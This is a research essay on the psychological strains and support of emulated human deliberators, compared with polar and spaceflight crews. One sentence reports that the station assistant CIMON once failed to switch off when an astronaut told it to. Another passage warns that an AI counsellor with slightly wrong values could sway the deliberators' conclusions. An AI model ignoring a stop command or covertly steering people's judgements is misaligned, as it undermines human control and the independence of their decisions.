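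Control over one's schedule should carry over well to emulated deliberators, because it depends mainly on how a person understands their choices and hardly at all on the body. Giving them this control might also be unavoidable. At a speed-up of 1,000, a supervisor who took an hour to approve next week's timetable would keep them waiting for six weeks. The people outside would probably be as anxious as the staff in Moscow, and with better reason, since they could miss a whole line of argument during an hour's break.

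Letting the deliberators plan their own work would also reduce a supervisor's influence on their conclusions, because whoever sets the timetable decides which questions get the most attention and when a discussion stops. But the deliberators would need to share that power, or one forceful colleague could gain the same influence.

Deliberators with a good kitchen and control over their day would still have to think about what humanity should value, which is in some respects a worse job than any on a space station. An astronaut who repairs a pump can check whether it works, but a deliberator who spends a year on how much weight to give people not yet born may finish with a view that her colleagues reject, and nobody can look up who was right. She can't easily tell whether she is making progress or how much remains to be done. All three kinds of monotony could affect her. She might run out of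 new ideas and have little to do, go over the same arguments for decades, or begin to suspect that the questions have no answers.

Some academic philosophers do this sort of work happily for forty years, but they also teach, referee papers, debate new people at conferences and do practical jobs at home, so the philosophy alone may not explain why they stayed happy.

### A possible week

The table gives one way to surround the assignment with other work. It is only an illustration, and no crew has tested it.

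| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Deliberation about values, alone and in groups | 18 |
| Problems with checkable answers | 8 |
| Practical projects | 8 |
| Teaching and learning | 6 |
| Cooking, meals and household chores | 18 |
| Sport, music and games | 14 |
| Unplanned time | 40 |
| Sleep | 56 |

Suppose the deliberator who is thinking about future people works on her main question on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday she turns to a problem with a definite answer, such as whether four principles her group finds attractive contradict one another. A proof would settle that, and the group could use the result. She might also predict how some historical experiment turned out and then look it up in the library, which would give her regular evidence about how far to trust her confidence.

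On Thursday she works on a boat that she and two colleagues have been building since spring. If the simulated water behaves like real water, the boat will float or sink regardless of anyone's opinion. On Friday she teaches statistics to a colleague who is teaching her Greek. Teaching lets her enjoy another person's progress when her own is hard to see. A group of six would eventually run out of things to teach one another, and would then have to learn new subjects first, which a large library would make possible. Everyone has the weekend free.

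An obvious drawback of this plan is that only 18 hours of a 40-hour working week go to the assignment. A project that needed a fixed number of hours of deliberation would take 2.2 times as long as it would if all forty were used. At a speed-up of 1,000, work that would otherwise fill a subjective century would take 81 days outside instead of 37. The loss might be much smaller in practice, since people seldom do their best work in hours thirty to forty of a week of hard thinking. Eighteen hours a week for a century would still come to about 94,000 hours of deliberation.

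Any weekly timetable would become monotonous if people followed it for a century, or about 5,200 weeks. The deliberators would need to be able to rearrange it, take long holidays, or spend a year on boats. Some might prefer to work on one question for months without interruption, and the mixed results among the six men in Moscow are a reason not to impose one pattern on everyone.

### Chores that nobody needs

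A sceptic might object that simulated work would feel pointless to anyone who knew it was simulated. The boat carries no cargo, and the operators can restore it if it sinks. In the discussion with Armstrong and Dai, one participant imagined a virtual town where the shops would always have food and the pipes would never need repair. All practical work there would be optional, and making the pipes leak to keep people busy would create artificial chores.

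People already put great effort into things that nobody needs. They play chess, learn dead languages, and practise the cello for years without expecting to perform. A chess player can lose sleep over a game while knowing that nothing outside it depends on the result. Such activities have their own standards and difficulties, which should survive in a simulation.

Analog missions offer some support for this reply. CHAPEA's crews knew that their Mars walks took place in a hangar. Ross Elder, the second crew's commander and a test pilot, still found the walks and the robotic exploration "uncannily similar" to taking part in a flight, according to Jspace News. But the walks also served a purpose outside the simulation, because NASA wanted data from them, whereas a deliberator's work mending a fence would not.

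The reply is also weaker for a whole life than for a hobby. Most people who play chess have other things that depend on them, and it is not clear that games and study would be enough for somebody who had nothing else for eighty years. Relying on one another could partly meet the deliberators' need to have things depend on them. If one of them cooks for five friends, how well the friends eat depends on the cook, and their pleasure would be as real as anything else about them, even if none of them could starve.

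Letting the deliberators decide how much maintenance their town requires, and being honest with them about it, would probably help too. Goemaere and colleagues' results suggest that people accept a task more willingly when they feel free and when someone explains the reason for it. Some deliberators might choose a garden that dies if nobody waters it. But if the designers secretly made a roof leak, they would damage trust just as secret stand-ins for relatives would.

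### A narrow assignment or a full life

The week of theorem-proving that Armstrong considered fairly safe would not need varied work, leisure or control over one's day, because almost anyone chosen for it could bear a week of mathematics and would have little time to change.

Questions about values are harder to divide into week-long tasks. Suppose a fresh copy took over every Monday and each copy left notes that took twenty minutes to read. After 120 weeks, the next copy would need its whole 40-hour working week to read them all. Summaries would be quicker to read, but whoever wrote them would decide which arguments later copies saw.

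Giving one person decades and a full life avoids that problem but risks value drift. Somebody who has spent fifty years teaching, building boats and making close friends will probably care about different things by the end, and some of those changes may be drift. Another participant in the same discussion worried more about a copy that had simply lived for ten thousand years than about one that had spent them on a single problem. They made an exception for questions about the nature of ethics, where some change in values was probably the point.

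But a narrow life isn't necessarily safer for the deliberators' values. Someone else in the discussion worried less about values drifting than about values becoming fixed in the wrong place, as in old people whose opinions formed in their youth and no longer change in response to the world. Spending decades on one question with the same few colleagues could plausibly have that effect. It could also leave a person so bored or resentful that she would accept any conclusion that let her stop. A project could therefore keep narrow assignments short and use them for questions whose answers somebody can check. For questions that need decades, it would probably have to accept the changes that come with a full life.

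## How far can choosing the right people prevent trouble?

Selection can keep out people who are already unwell, but it predicts only a modest part of how everyone else will cope with isolation. It could work better for emulated deliberators, because a project could try candidates in the actual environment and copy those who did well. But whoever chooses the deliberators also influences what they will conclude.

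### From 12,000 applicants to ten

Crew selectors usually start by excluding people with conditions that could become dangerous in isolation, then look for people whose traits suit the mission.

*NASA's Behavioral Health and Performance Services for Long Duration Human Spaceflight Missions* (Beven) describes how NASA chose its 2021 astronaut class. More than 12,000 people applied, 120 had a first interview, 30 reached the final round and 10 were selected. Each finalist took about six hours of psychological tests, spent three and a half hours with a psychologist and a psychiatrist, and did two days of individual and team exercises while psychologists watched. The finalists also rated one another.

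The psychiatric examination establishes whether an applicant has, or has had, a mental disorder. Historically, NASA has disqualified about 2% of applicants at this step. Psychologists separately rate each finalist's suitability, based on abilities such as resilience, teamwork and living in a small group. This rating is only advice to the selection board. Because people change, NASA has also given every astronaut a short psychological interview each year since 2008, as Dev and colleagues report.

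The American Antarctic programme has broader grounds for exclusion. According to Palinkas, in *On the Ice*, it turns away people with a history of psychiatric disorder, people with current symptoms, and anyone the examiners consider at risk. *Review on Psychological Test for Personnel Selection in Long Duration Mission*, citing research from 2007, reports that the British Antarctic Survey used no psychological tests. Experienced Antarctic staff instead chose people through interviews and their own judgement, and the medical examination included only a basic check of mental state.

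About 5% of Americans who winter over still develop a disorder serious enough to need treatment. Palinkas notes that this is no higher than in the general population, but these people had all passed screening. The Institute of Medicine reports 2.3% for Australian stations, though the two programmes may not have counted the same things. Nobody sends unscreened crews for comparison, so we can't tell how many breakdowns screening prevents.

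### What predicts a good winter?

*Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, 2000) is the largest study of this question, covering 657 American men who wintered over between 1963 and 1974. Before leaving, the men answered questionnaires about their background, five personality traits and six interpersonal needs, such as how much affection they wanted from others. During the winter, they reported their symptoms of depression, supervisors and crewmates rated their performance, and crewmates named the people best suited to wintering over.

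All the predictors together, including crew size and the harshness of the station, explained 9% to 17% of the variation in these outcomes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

Some of the traits that helped are surprising. Men did better on more than one measure if they had served in the military, were not prone to worry and distress, and wanted little affection. They also did better if they were less outgoing and less conscientious. Palinkas suggests that a station frustrates people who need order and achievement, because equipment fails and supplies don't arrive. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments*, a study of volunteers in bed-rest research, raises a similar possibility about people with a very strong drive to achieve. Affection is also scarce at a station, where crewmates protect what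 little privacy they have and are often struggling with the same problems.

Selectors usually look for a different profile. *Sensation seeking and adaptation in parabonauts* describes it as conscientious, open to new experience and emotionally stable, with outgoing people suiting some missions better than others. The Antarctic results come from young institutions staffed entirely by men, many of them from the Navy, so they may not describe the ideal winterer today. They still show that the same trait can be helpful or harmful depending on the setting.

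Later research supports a simpler predictor, which is depressive symptoms before departure. In a study of 119 men and women who wintered over in 1989, these were the only pre-departure measure that independently predicted depressive symptoms late in the winter. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a study of Japanese expedition members, found that mild symptoms before departure and a tendency to worry both predicted depression.

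Palinkas concludes that behaviour in isolation depends more on the situation than on stable traits. In the 1989 study, several measures of personality and coping taken during the winter were related to depressive symptoms at the time, although the same kinds of measures taken before departure had predicted little. This evidence is only partly convincing, because depressed people may describe their own personalities more gloomily. But if he is right, observing someone living in a place is the best test of how they will live there.

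### Why tests look weak among people already chosen

The figures are also low because researchers can follow only the people who went, all of whom had already passed the screening. When everyone in a study has a similar score, the score can't explain much of the difference between them, a problem statisticians call restricted range.

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, give a worked example. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.50 with job performance among all applicants, and an employer hires only those with the highest scores. The correlation among the people hired is then

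correlation among those hired = R × u ÷ √(1 − R² + R² × u²),

where R is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer hires the top tenth, u is 0.41.

| Share of applicants hired | Correlation among those hired | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 25% |
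| Top half | 0.33 | 11% |
| Top tenth | 0.23 | 5% |
| Top twentieth | 0.21 | 4% |

The test is equally good in every row, but an employer who looked only at the top tenth might abandon it. In that group, a slightly worse test that played no part in the hiring has a correlation of 0.31, so it would appear better.

The surest way around this problem is to admit people regardless of their scores. The Army Air Forces' *Stanines* describes how the service did this with about 1,000 men in 1943 and 1944, mixing them in with its other trainee pilots. The men with low scores were very poor prospects. Doing the same at the South Pole would be riskier, because someone who breaks down there in May has to stay until spring, while a failed trainee pilot could return to the ground.

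The Antarctic predictions would probably still be weak after correcting for restricted range. If the screeners had rejected the lower half of volunteers on exactly the measures in the study, the 9% to 17% of variation explained would correspond to roughly 21% to 36% among all volunteers, which still leaves most of it unexplained. The real correction is probably smaller, because the screeners also relied on interviews and looked mainly for illness. Removing only the lowest 2% would lower a correlation only from 0.50 to 0.48.

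### Putting a crew together

Individually suitable people can still make a bad crew. NASA (2022) reviewed research on astronaut teams and warned especially about faultlines, which are divisions that arise when several differences between people coincide. When a lone American astronaut joined cosmonauts on the Russian station Mir, nationality, cultural values and the roles of host and guest all separated the astronaut from the rest of the crew. The astronaut withdrew and had symptoms of depression.

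Compatibility should matter more on longer missions. In a 2014 survey, experts rated the importance of living well in a small group at 71 out of 100 for six months on a space station, and 94 for a mission of up to three years to a destination such as Mars. Yet NASA found that its own way of composing teams "lacks systematic and data-driven rigor".

Palinkas compared three winter crews at the South Pole. One had split into three groups of five, who spent their free time separately in the library, the bar and the biomedical area, plus six people who belonged to none. In another, 16 of the 27 members saw themselves as one group, and the rest had looser ties to it. The divided crew was more tense, depressed and angry all winter. But this compares only one crew of each kind, so the divisions may not have caused the difference, and unhappy people may be more likely to form cliques. Blackadder-Weinstein,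 Leon and colleagues concluded in *Individual attributes, values, and goals of an all-military women Antarctic expedition* (2019) that two very dominant members had harmed the team.

Agencies also try to prevent trouble by training people together. NASA sends new astronauts into the wilderness to practise leadership and teamwork, and teaches them to manage conflict and work with colleagues from other cultures. Crews bound for Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica, had two days of training in self-reflection, team-building and communication problems, according to *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*. Research on other kinds of teams shows that such training generally works, but NASA found few studies testing it for spaceflight. Flight controllers who held structured discussions after each simulation qualified in half the usual time. But astronauts may hardly know their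 crewmates at launch, because their training schedules keep them apart.

### Choosing people to emulate

Selection finds people who can bear the strains that the countermeasures in earlier sections don't relieve. A person's temperament should survive a faithful scan, so tests that worked on the original should also work for the emulation. But the designers would first have to decide what the simulated world would be like, because the right temperament depends on the setting. People who wanted a lot of affection did badly at stations where nobody had much to give, though they might do very well in a house with a spouse and old friends nearby.

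A project could choose from far more people than a space agency can, because deliberators would not need to be fit enough for a launch or know how to repair a pump. A frail 80-year-old philosopher could take part. The next table shows how much a larger pool might help if test scores had a correlation of 0.4 with how well people cope and the project chose the top scorer.

| People tested | Expected advantage over the average candidate, in standard deviations | Chance of coping worse than the average candidate |
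|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2% |

Even a weak test helps a good deal when there are many candidates, although each thousandfold increase in their number brings a smaller gain than the last. The table is optimistic, because no test is as accurate at the extremes as in the middle of the range. The correlation also comes from single-winter stays.

Trials could replace much of this guesswork. A project could start an emulated candidate in the actual virtual deliberation environment and see how the first subjective year went. At a speed-up of 1,000, a hundred such trials would take less than nine hours if run at once, or about 37 days if run one after another. The same method would work for teams. Thirty candidates can form 593,775 different groups of six, and a space agency can send only one of them on each mission. A project could try a few hundred,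 then copy the best group as it was at the end of its third year, with its friendships and habits intact.

One good trial would prove little, because copies from the same snapshot can have different lives. If a quarter of all copies broke down, ten in a row would still get through about one time in eighteen. It would take about a hundred successes in a row to be reasonably sure that the risk was below 3%. These figures also apply only to the length of the trial, so finding out how a person copes in the fiftieth year would require a copy to live through fifty years.

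### People who exist for a test

An emulated candidate can presumably suffer, so a failed trial may be a catastrophe for the person in it. If 5% broke down, as in the American Antarctic programme, running a hundred trials to measure the rate would harm about five people. The other 95 would finish the year with memories and friends, but the project might want to keep only six of them.

Deleting the rest would be hard to defend, even if the originals had agreed to it before the scan. It would also spoil the trials, because a candidate who expected deletion would have a much stronger reason to hide symptoms than an astronaut who might lose a flight.

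A project could instead promise that every candidate could go on living, whatever the result. This might not take much computing power, because slower emulations need less of it. A hundred rejected candidates at normal speed would need about a tenth as much as one deliberator at a speed-up of 1,000, although each would still need its own storage. At that normal speed, they could also talk to their families without delay. But the promise would have no end date, and it would do little for someone whose breakdown had been severe.

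Some of the testing could take place before anyone is scanned. The originals could spend six months living together in an ordinary house, with a job to do and the freedom to leave. That would reveal the obvious quarrels and let the group get to know one another without creating any emulations. It could not show how they would react to being emulations, so researchers would probably still want to run a few trials with emulations, which they could stop at the first sign of serious distress.

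### Calm people and their opinions

A space agency can choose calm, agreeable people without worrying much about their moral views. Choosing deliberators the same way could bias the answers before any deliberation began. In surveys, mostly from Western countries, people who are more open to new experience tend to be more liberal, and conscientious people tend to be somewhat more conservative. These correlations are weak, but strict selection magnifies their effect. If the public is evenly divided on a question, and one answer has a correlation of only 0.2 with high suitability scores, about 70% of the top 1% of scorers would give that answer.

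A group chosen to fit the Antarctic profile, made up of people who want little affection, might be content for a century and then give too little weight to love and friendship in their account of a good future. Excluding people can also remove relevant experience. *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments*, which concerns volunteers for isolated sleep experiments, lists former political prisoners among the people whom screeners may exclude. That may be sensible for a sleep experiment, but former political prisoners know more than most people about living under a tyrant, as those who have recovered from severe depression do about how bad suffering can be.

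Copying the best candidate would make this worse. If the original has never taken animals seriously, ten copies may overlook the same arguments about them, and their agreement would be little better than one person's opinion. Copies do have one good use. If several start from the same snapshot, work separately and reach different conclusions, something other than their shared character and starting beliefs must have caused the difference, and the project would know to be suspicious.

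Choosing people for their present values also wouldn't guarantee that they keep those values. In a study by Blackadder-Weinstein and colleagues, military women valued tradition less and conformity more after their expedition than before it. The study apparently had no comparison group, so the expedition may not have caused these changes.

### A representative group or a safe one

One response is to choose deliberators by lottery and adapt the world to whoever is chosen. Designers could give an anxious person more privacy and a sociable one more company, which isn't possible at a polar station. But a small group could not be representative. A view that 10% of people hold would be missing from more than half of all random groups of six, but almost never from a group of a hundred. A later section discusses how many people a simulated world could hold. A lottery would also leave out everyone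 who refused to be scanned, who may differ from volunteers in the opinions that matter.

Another response is to exclude people only for clear dangers, such as a current severe illness or a record of violence towards others. Past depression would not disqualify anyone. This would preserve far more variety than NASA's methods do, but more of the deliberators would run into trouble. Even strict screening would not prevent all such trouble. If everyone had an independent 5% chance of a serious disorder each year, fewer than one in a hundred would get through a century without one. Real risks are more uneven, and many people recover, but any group that stays for decades will need access to help and a way to leave.

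The two responses work well together. A project could hold a lottery among willing people, ask everyone for their moral and political views, and then exclude the few who would be in clear danger. If the remaining group's views differed noticeably from those of the full list, the project could draw more people with the underrepresented views. This group would be less placid than a crew of astronauts and would probably need more care, but that seems worth accepting for questions about values. For a week of proving theorems, a project could choose as strictly as NASA does, since a proof is valid whatever the temperament of the person who found it.

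## What psychological support helps, and who could give it inside a simulation?

Crews value private conversation with someone they trust, and training in handling stress and conflict probably helps too, although hardly anyone has compared supported crews with unsupported ones. Both should work on emulated people if they work on ordinary ones. Deciding who should give the support is harder, because a counsellor who talked privately with a deliberator for decades could influence the deliberator's conclusions.

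### Twenty minutes a fortnight

Every two weeks, usually at the weekend, each astronaut on the International Space Station has a private video call with a psychiatrist or psychologist. According to Beven, the call lasts 15 to 20 minutes and nobody records it. The two discuss sleep, tiredness, workload, mood, family, relations with crewmates and mission control, and everyday matters such as the food. Beven credits the Russians with inventing these calls for the Salyut 6 space station, but *Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* (Gushin, Ryumin and colleagues, 2021), which describes the Russian system, credits NASA.

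Five specialists support each astronaut. Their work starts well before launch, with questions such as who should break bad news from home. One crew member learns to recognise delirium and severe depression, and the station's medicine chest contains antidepressants and antipsychotics, although Beven knows of no report that anyone has taken them in space. Astronauts also receive care packages and may have two private calls per mission with a celebrity of their choice. After landing, they have three more interviews about how they are settling back into family life and which kinds of support helped. The last interview is 30 to 45 days after landing.

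The Russian support group tries to match each kind of strain with a specific remedy. It counters monotony by sending each cosmonaut films, music and books that suit their tastes, and loneliness by arranging family calls, informal chats with ground staff and private talks with psychologists. During a 520-day simulated flight to Mars, one crew member had serious psychological difficulties that disappeared after supervisors added spices and dishes from the person's own country to the food. Someone presumably had to ask the crew member what was wrong to find this remedy. The same crew became less interested in guidance from the ground as the months passed, but its need for psychological support grew.

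Gushin and colleagues consider the system proven because it has served dozens of long expeditions, but this evidence is as indirect as NASA's. There is hardly any evidence for group debriefs specifically. Sharp and colleagues list regular discussions with a facilitator among the standard countermeasures. Flight controllers qualified sooner after such discussions, but they were learning a job rather than trying to get along in a confined space.

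### A computer course for three crews

The HI-SEAS crews on Mauna Loa could not talk to a psychologist live because of the simulated communication delay. They tested a computer course called Expedition-APPP (Expedition Application for Peak Psychological Performance), the self-guided programme mentioned in the section on virtual nature. Its depression module has six sessions in which a psychologist on video helps the user choose a problem, list possible solutions, pick one and make a plan. The software tracks the user's symptoms and adapts to their answers. A six-session stress module teaches breathing exercises, problem-solving and how to weigh the evidence for an upsetting thought. In the conflict module, users make choices that improve or worsen a simulated quarrel.

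Lyons and colleagues gave the course to three successive crews of six, who spent 8 to 12 months in the dome. Only the first crew had the stress module. Each crew received the course after several months of isolation, completed the required parts and could then return to it whenever they liked. After each mission, the researchers interviewed every crew member individually for 28 to 52 minutes.

The designers meant the course for individuals, but its main benefit may have been that everyone had taken it, which gave crewmates a common vocabulary for disagreements. During one conflict, a crew went back to a course diagram showing how a listener interprets a remark and then replies to that interpretation. Two people tried to use the problem-solving method to help a friend who seemed depressed. Another used it to get more sleep after too many late nights playing games with crewmates.

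The course was less suitable for people who were already struggling. One crew member who became depressed said that watching videos on a computer was the last thing they wanted to do, and that a real person would at least be trying to help. Another pointed out that the first session took over an hour, which is a lot for a depressed person. Almost everyone found the details hard to remember. One person, who already had ways of coping, resented a computer program that would "nitpick" them.

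Earlier research found that the depression module improved symptoms in adults on Earth. The interviews can't show whether it prevented depression or quarrels in the dome, because every crew took the course. The interviews suggest that a crew should take it together, with refreshers, and that a depressed person also needs someone to talk to.

### Mindfulness, biofeedback and colleagues

Mindfulness training teaches people to notice their thoughts and feelings without immediately reacting. Smith and colleagues mention courses for astronauts, but these were still in development. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *GenAI-DBT*. They randomly assigned 45 university students to learn mindfulness skills from a specially designed AI program, a general chatbot or a web page. Students kept up with the special program in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for the web page and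 42% for the chatbot. The study was too small to establish any health benefit.

Biofeedback shows people live readings from their bodies, such as heart rate, so they can learn to calm themselves. Aroyo, Cuadro Fechino and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality System with Biofeedback for Mental Health and Wellbeing*, combined it with a virtual reality headset at an Antarctic base. The sensors worked reliably, though the cold weakened the batteries. Exciting and relaxing scenes produced different bodily responses. People with Antarctic experience thought the system could help them escape the routine, while those without such experience tended to see it only as entertainment. The study was testing whether the equipment was practical, so it did not measure whether the system kept anyone well. The trial of brain-activity training on simulated Moon missions, described in the second section, found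 no significant effect on inflammation.

Support from colleagues has more research behind it, mostly from other professions. *Workplace Social Support and Behavioral Health Prior to Long-Duration Spaceflight* (Deming and Vasterling, 2017) reviews studies of people whose work resembles an astronaut's in at least one respect. Those with more support at work tended to have better mental health, especially after stressful events. An employer can provide support directly or train colleagues to give and accept it. Good mental health may be the cause of some of this association, because people who have it probably find it easier to make friends at work.

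### Can a chatbot help?

A crew on the way to Mars could talk to a chatbot without any delay. Gushin and colleagues propose voice assistants that would listen, pass on news, play games and estimate a cosmonaut's mood from their voice and face. But researchers have tried little of this with crews. Sharp and colleagues searched for studies up to April 2024 and found 19, all of virtual reality. CIMON, the space station's robotic assistant, was there to help with work. It once failed to switch off when the astronaut told it to.

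Trials with the general public provide indirect evidence. The strongest is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot and that symptoms among those with depression fell by 51% on average. Users said they could trust it about as much as a human professional.

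The comparison group was on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). So the trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist. Some of the 51% improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst.

A therapy chatbot may not need much specialised design. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, with no significant difference between them. However, with about sixty people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a medium or larger difference.

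Reviews that combine many trials are less encouraging than the Therabot result. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 people and found an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations for depression but almost none for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found a similar average benefit for depression, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true average could be zero. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites an analysis of 32 trials in which the benefits did not consistently last.

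Evidence about longer use is scarce. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a chatbot for up to 12 months. Average symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, but 57% of the users were in a group that did not respond to the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers worked for the developer. On this evidence, chatbots probably help some depressed people for some weeks. Someone with only five other people to talk to might benefit more than these users, or might tire of the chatbot sooner.

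### Why astronauts keep quiet

Even a good counsellor can do little for people who hide their problems. Astronauts told the Institute of Medicine that after a meeting with a flight surgeon, the doctor responsible for their health, "the best you can do is come out even", because a symptom might keep them off their next flight. They did not know how NASA chose its crews, so those who weren't chosen could suspect that something they had told a doctor was the reason. A culture of stoicism made them even more reluctant to report problems. Hiding problems can be dangerous. Psychiatric Times describes a Russian commander who took too many sleeping pills without telling the doctors on the ground and had several problems as a result.

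Confidential calls should make it easier to speak up, and Smith and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some astronauts welcome them. But the group that supports astronauts in orbit also advises NASA on whom to select, and its duties include consulting flight directors and programme managers, according to NASA slides on behavioural risk. Astronauts therefore can't be certain who will learn of a worry they share. Military and prison doctors have similarly divided duties, though the American armed forces at least ask patients to sign a statement of who else may use their medical records.

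Strict secrecy also has drawbacks. The Institute of Medicine found that NASA had left health data unanalysed to protect astronauts' privacy, and warned that later astronauts might therefore have to undergo unnecessary experiments. It compared astronauts to workers in the first nuclear power plants. Doctors would be justified in monitoring those workers closely, but could monitor less closely by the time the twentieth plant opened. The Institute wanted NASA to collect health data routinely, under a policy that astronauts helped write, and to explain how it chose crews.

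### Would the support work on an emulation?

Private talks can relieve several strains, including worry, resentment and the lack of anyone neutral to complain to. The designers of a virtual deliberation environment could remove some causes of strain, such as bad food or a noisy bedroom, but not disagreements between colleagues or the difficulty of the assignment. Talking and learning depend mainly on language, memory and trust, so they should still work in the simulation if the emulation is faithful. The deliberators could also take a course in handling conflict before the scan, but they would probably need refreshers inside, since most of the HI-SEAS crew members had trouble remembering the details of theirs.

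Medicines would be harder to transfer, because a virtual antidepressant would do nothing unless the emulation included the chemistry the drug acts on. Operators might instead be able to change a deliberator's mood directly, which the next section discusses.

A human counsellor at normal speed would be of little use, because at a speed-up of 1,000, a fortnight passes inside the simulation during one of NASA's calls. Everyday support would have to come from someone or something that ran about as fast as the deliberators.

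### Friends, emulated counsellors and AI

The deliberators could support one another, as the HI-SEAS crews did. They would understand the work, and nobody would have to create another emulation. But in a group of six, someone who needs to complain about a colleague may find that the only available listener is that colleague's best friend. Colleagues also have opinions on the questions under discussion, and a deliberator who is lonely and frightened may find an argument more convincing because the only person who comforted her believes it.

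An emulated counsellor could stay out of the deliberation, but would need about as much computing power as another deliberator. Seeing six people for twenty minutes each per fortnight would take only an hour a week, so the counsellor would need another occupation, friends and somebody to talk to about the job. Over a subjective century, the talks would add up to about 870 hours with each deliberator. Few people have spent that long discussing their private troubles with anyone, and the counsellor could influence the deliberators without meaning to.

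Replacing the counsellor every few years would limit this influence. The project could also start a fresh copy for each talk, but the deliberator would have to explain everything again. Each copy would also be a person, and the project would have to shut it down after twenty minutes or give it a life beyond the talk. Continuity probably matters for the deliberator too. In the study by Hull and colleagues, people who formed a good working relationship with the chatbot early on tended to improve more, although that doesn't prove the relationship caused the improvement.

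An AI counsellor might avoid these problems if it had no experiences of its own. It could be available at any hour and would not need friends. But the deliberators may be there to decide what goal a powerful AI should pursue, and a counsellor whose values were slightly wrong could influence their answer. If one system counselled all six, it might push them in the same direction, and people outside could mistake their agreement for six independent judgements. Using systems from several developers would reduce this risk, but by less if the developers had trained them on similar data.

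A mixture of support seems best, so that nobody relies on a single source of help. Trained colleagues could handle everyday troubles, software could teach skills and give reminders, and an emulated counsellor could see people who were seriously unwell.

### Reading distress directly

In principle, operators could read a deliberator's feelings from the emulation, so they might not need to ask her. Dev and colleagues report that researchers are already looking for ways to detect changes in astronauts' mental health earlier and without requiring them to talk. Smith and colleagues list several methods, including software that looks for stress in speech or tiredness in faces, but say it is unclear how much such data reveal about how a person feels. An emulation would provide far more data, down to the activity of every simulated cell, but someone would still have to work out which patterns meant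 despair and which meant concentration.

Even an accurate alarm would give mostly false warnings, because serious episodes are rare. Suppose operators check each of six deliberators once a day for a century of subjective time, or about 219,000 checks. If 5% of deliberators had a serious episode each year, there would be about 30 episodes. An alarm that caught 99% of them and gave a false warning on 1% of the other checks would still produce about 2,190 false warnings. Only about one warning in 75 would be real. At a speed-up of 1,000, operators would receive about 60 warnings per day of outside time, and a deliberator would live through about 17 hours for every minute an operator spent considering a warning.

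The alarm could still be useful if a warning led only to a friendly question from a counsellor inside the simulation. It would be much more dangerous if operators responded by restarting people from snapshots. Suppose careful thought about the far future sometimes leads to a bleak, distressing conclusion. If operators restarted every deliberator who became distressed, only those who reached more cheerful conclusions would finish, and the project would report an optimistic answer even if every bleak argument had been sound.

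Constant monitoring would also end privacy, which NASA calls a top priority for a crew's psychological well-being. An astronaut who resents mission control can keep the thought to herself. A deliberator who knew that operators could read her thoughts might avoid thinking about conclusions they would dislike, including that the project was wrong and should stop. This would be bad for her and make her views less informative.

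Giving the readings to the deliberator herself would avoid much of this harm. Smith and colleagues are developing a private tool with which people in extreme environments can track their own well-being, and an emulation could have a far more sensitive version. She could decide in advance that, if the readings suggested imminent danger, the system should tell her counsellor only that she needed a visit. The comparison with nuclear plants suggests closer monitoring in the first short trials, with the deliberators' consent, and less as people learned what usually went wrong. But whoever controlled the computer could break these rules unnoticed, so the deliberators would have to trust them or be able to check independently.

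### Rules for a counsellor

A project could first ensure that its counsellors gain nothing from any particular conclusion. It could guarantee their future whatever the deliberators decide, and let somebody other than the operators appoint and dismiss them. Counsellors should also have no say in whether a deliberator keeps the job, so that deliberators, unlike astronauts, could talk about their problems without risking it. This would remove the obvious conflicts of interest, but nobody is neutral about what humanity should value. An emulated counsellor, in particular, would care how the future treated emulations.

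Outsiders might therefore want to check what the counsellors had said. NASA's unrecorded calls encourage frankness but leave nothing to check. The project could keep sealed records, which auditors could open only after the work had ended and only if the deliberator agreed. However, a deliberator whom a counsellor had completely won over might be the least willing to agree, out of loyalty. Deliberators would probably also speak less freely if they knew they were being recorded.

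If deliberators were randomly assigned to two counsellors, half to each, auditors could check for the counsellors' influence without reading private conversations. They would look at whether people with the same counsellor had ended up with the same views. Six deliberators would be too few, because if they divided three to three on a question, the split would match their counsellors exactly by chance one time in ten. With eight deliberators who divided evenly, the chance would be about one in 35. Detecting subtler influence would take many more people.

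Limiting what counsellors may discuss would protect the deliberators' conclusions more directly. Suppose the deliberator from the second section, who was distressed by the question of how much future suffering to accept, can no longer sleep. Her counsellor could ask about her evenings, suggest a holiday or help her settle a quarrel, but could not tell her that her view of the future was too gloomy. Using the problem-solving method in Expedition-APPP to help her sleep would fit this rule. So would the exercise in weighing the evidence for an upsetting thought, if the thought were that her colleagues despised her. But if the thought were that most future lives will be miserable, the exercise would involve the counsellor in the deliberation itself.

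The limit could not be perfect, because lifting the deliberator's mood may change her judgement even if nobody mentions the question. She may overestimate how bad things are while depressed, and forget how bad they can be once she is content. She could write down her view while unwell and reconsider it after recovering, and her colleagues could read both versions. If she still held the bleak view once she was sleeping well, they would have less reason to dismiss it as a symptom. If she had changed her mind, she could explain which argument no longer convinced her, and they could judge the explanation.

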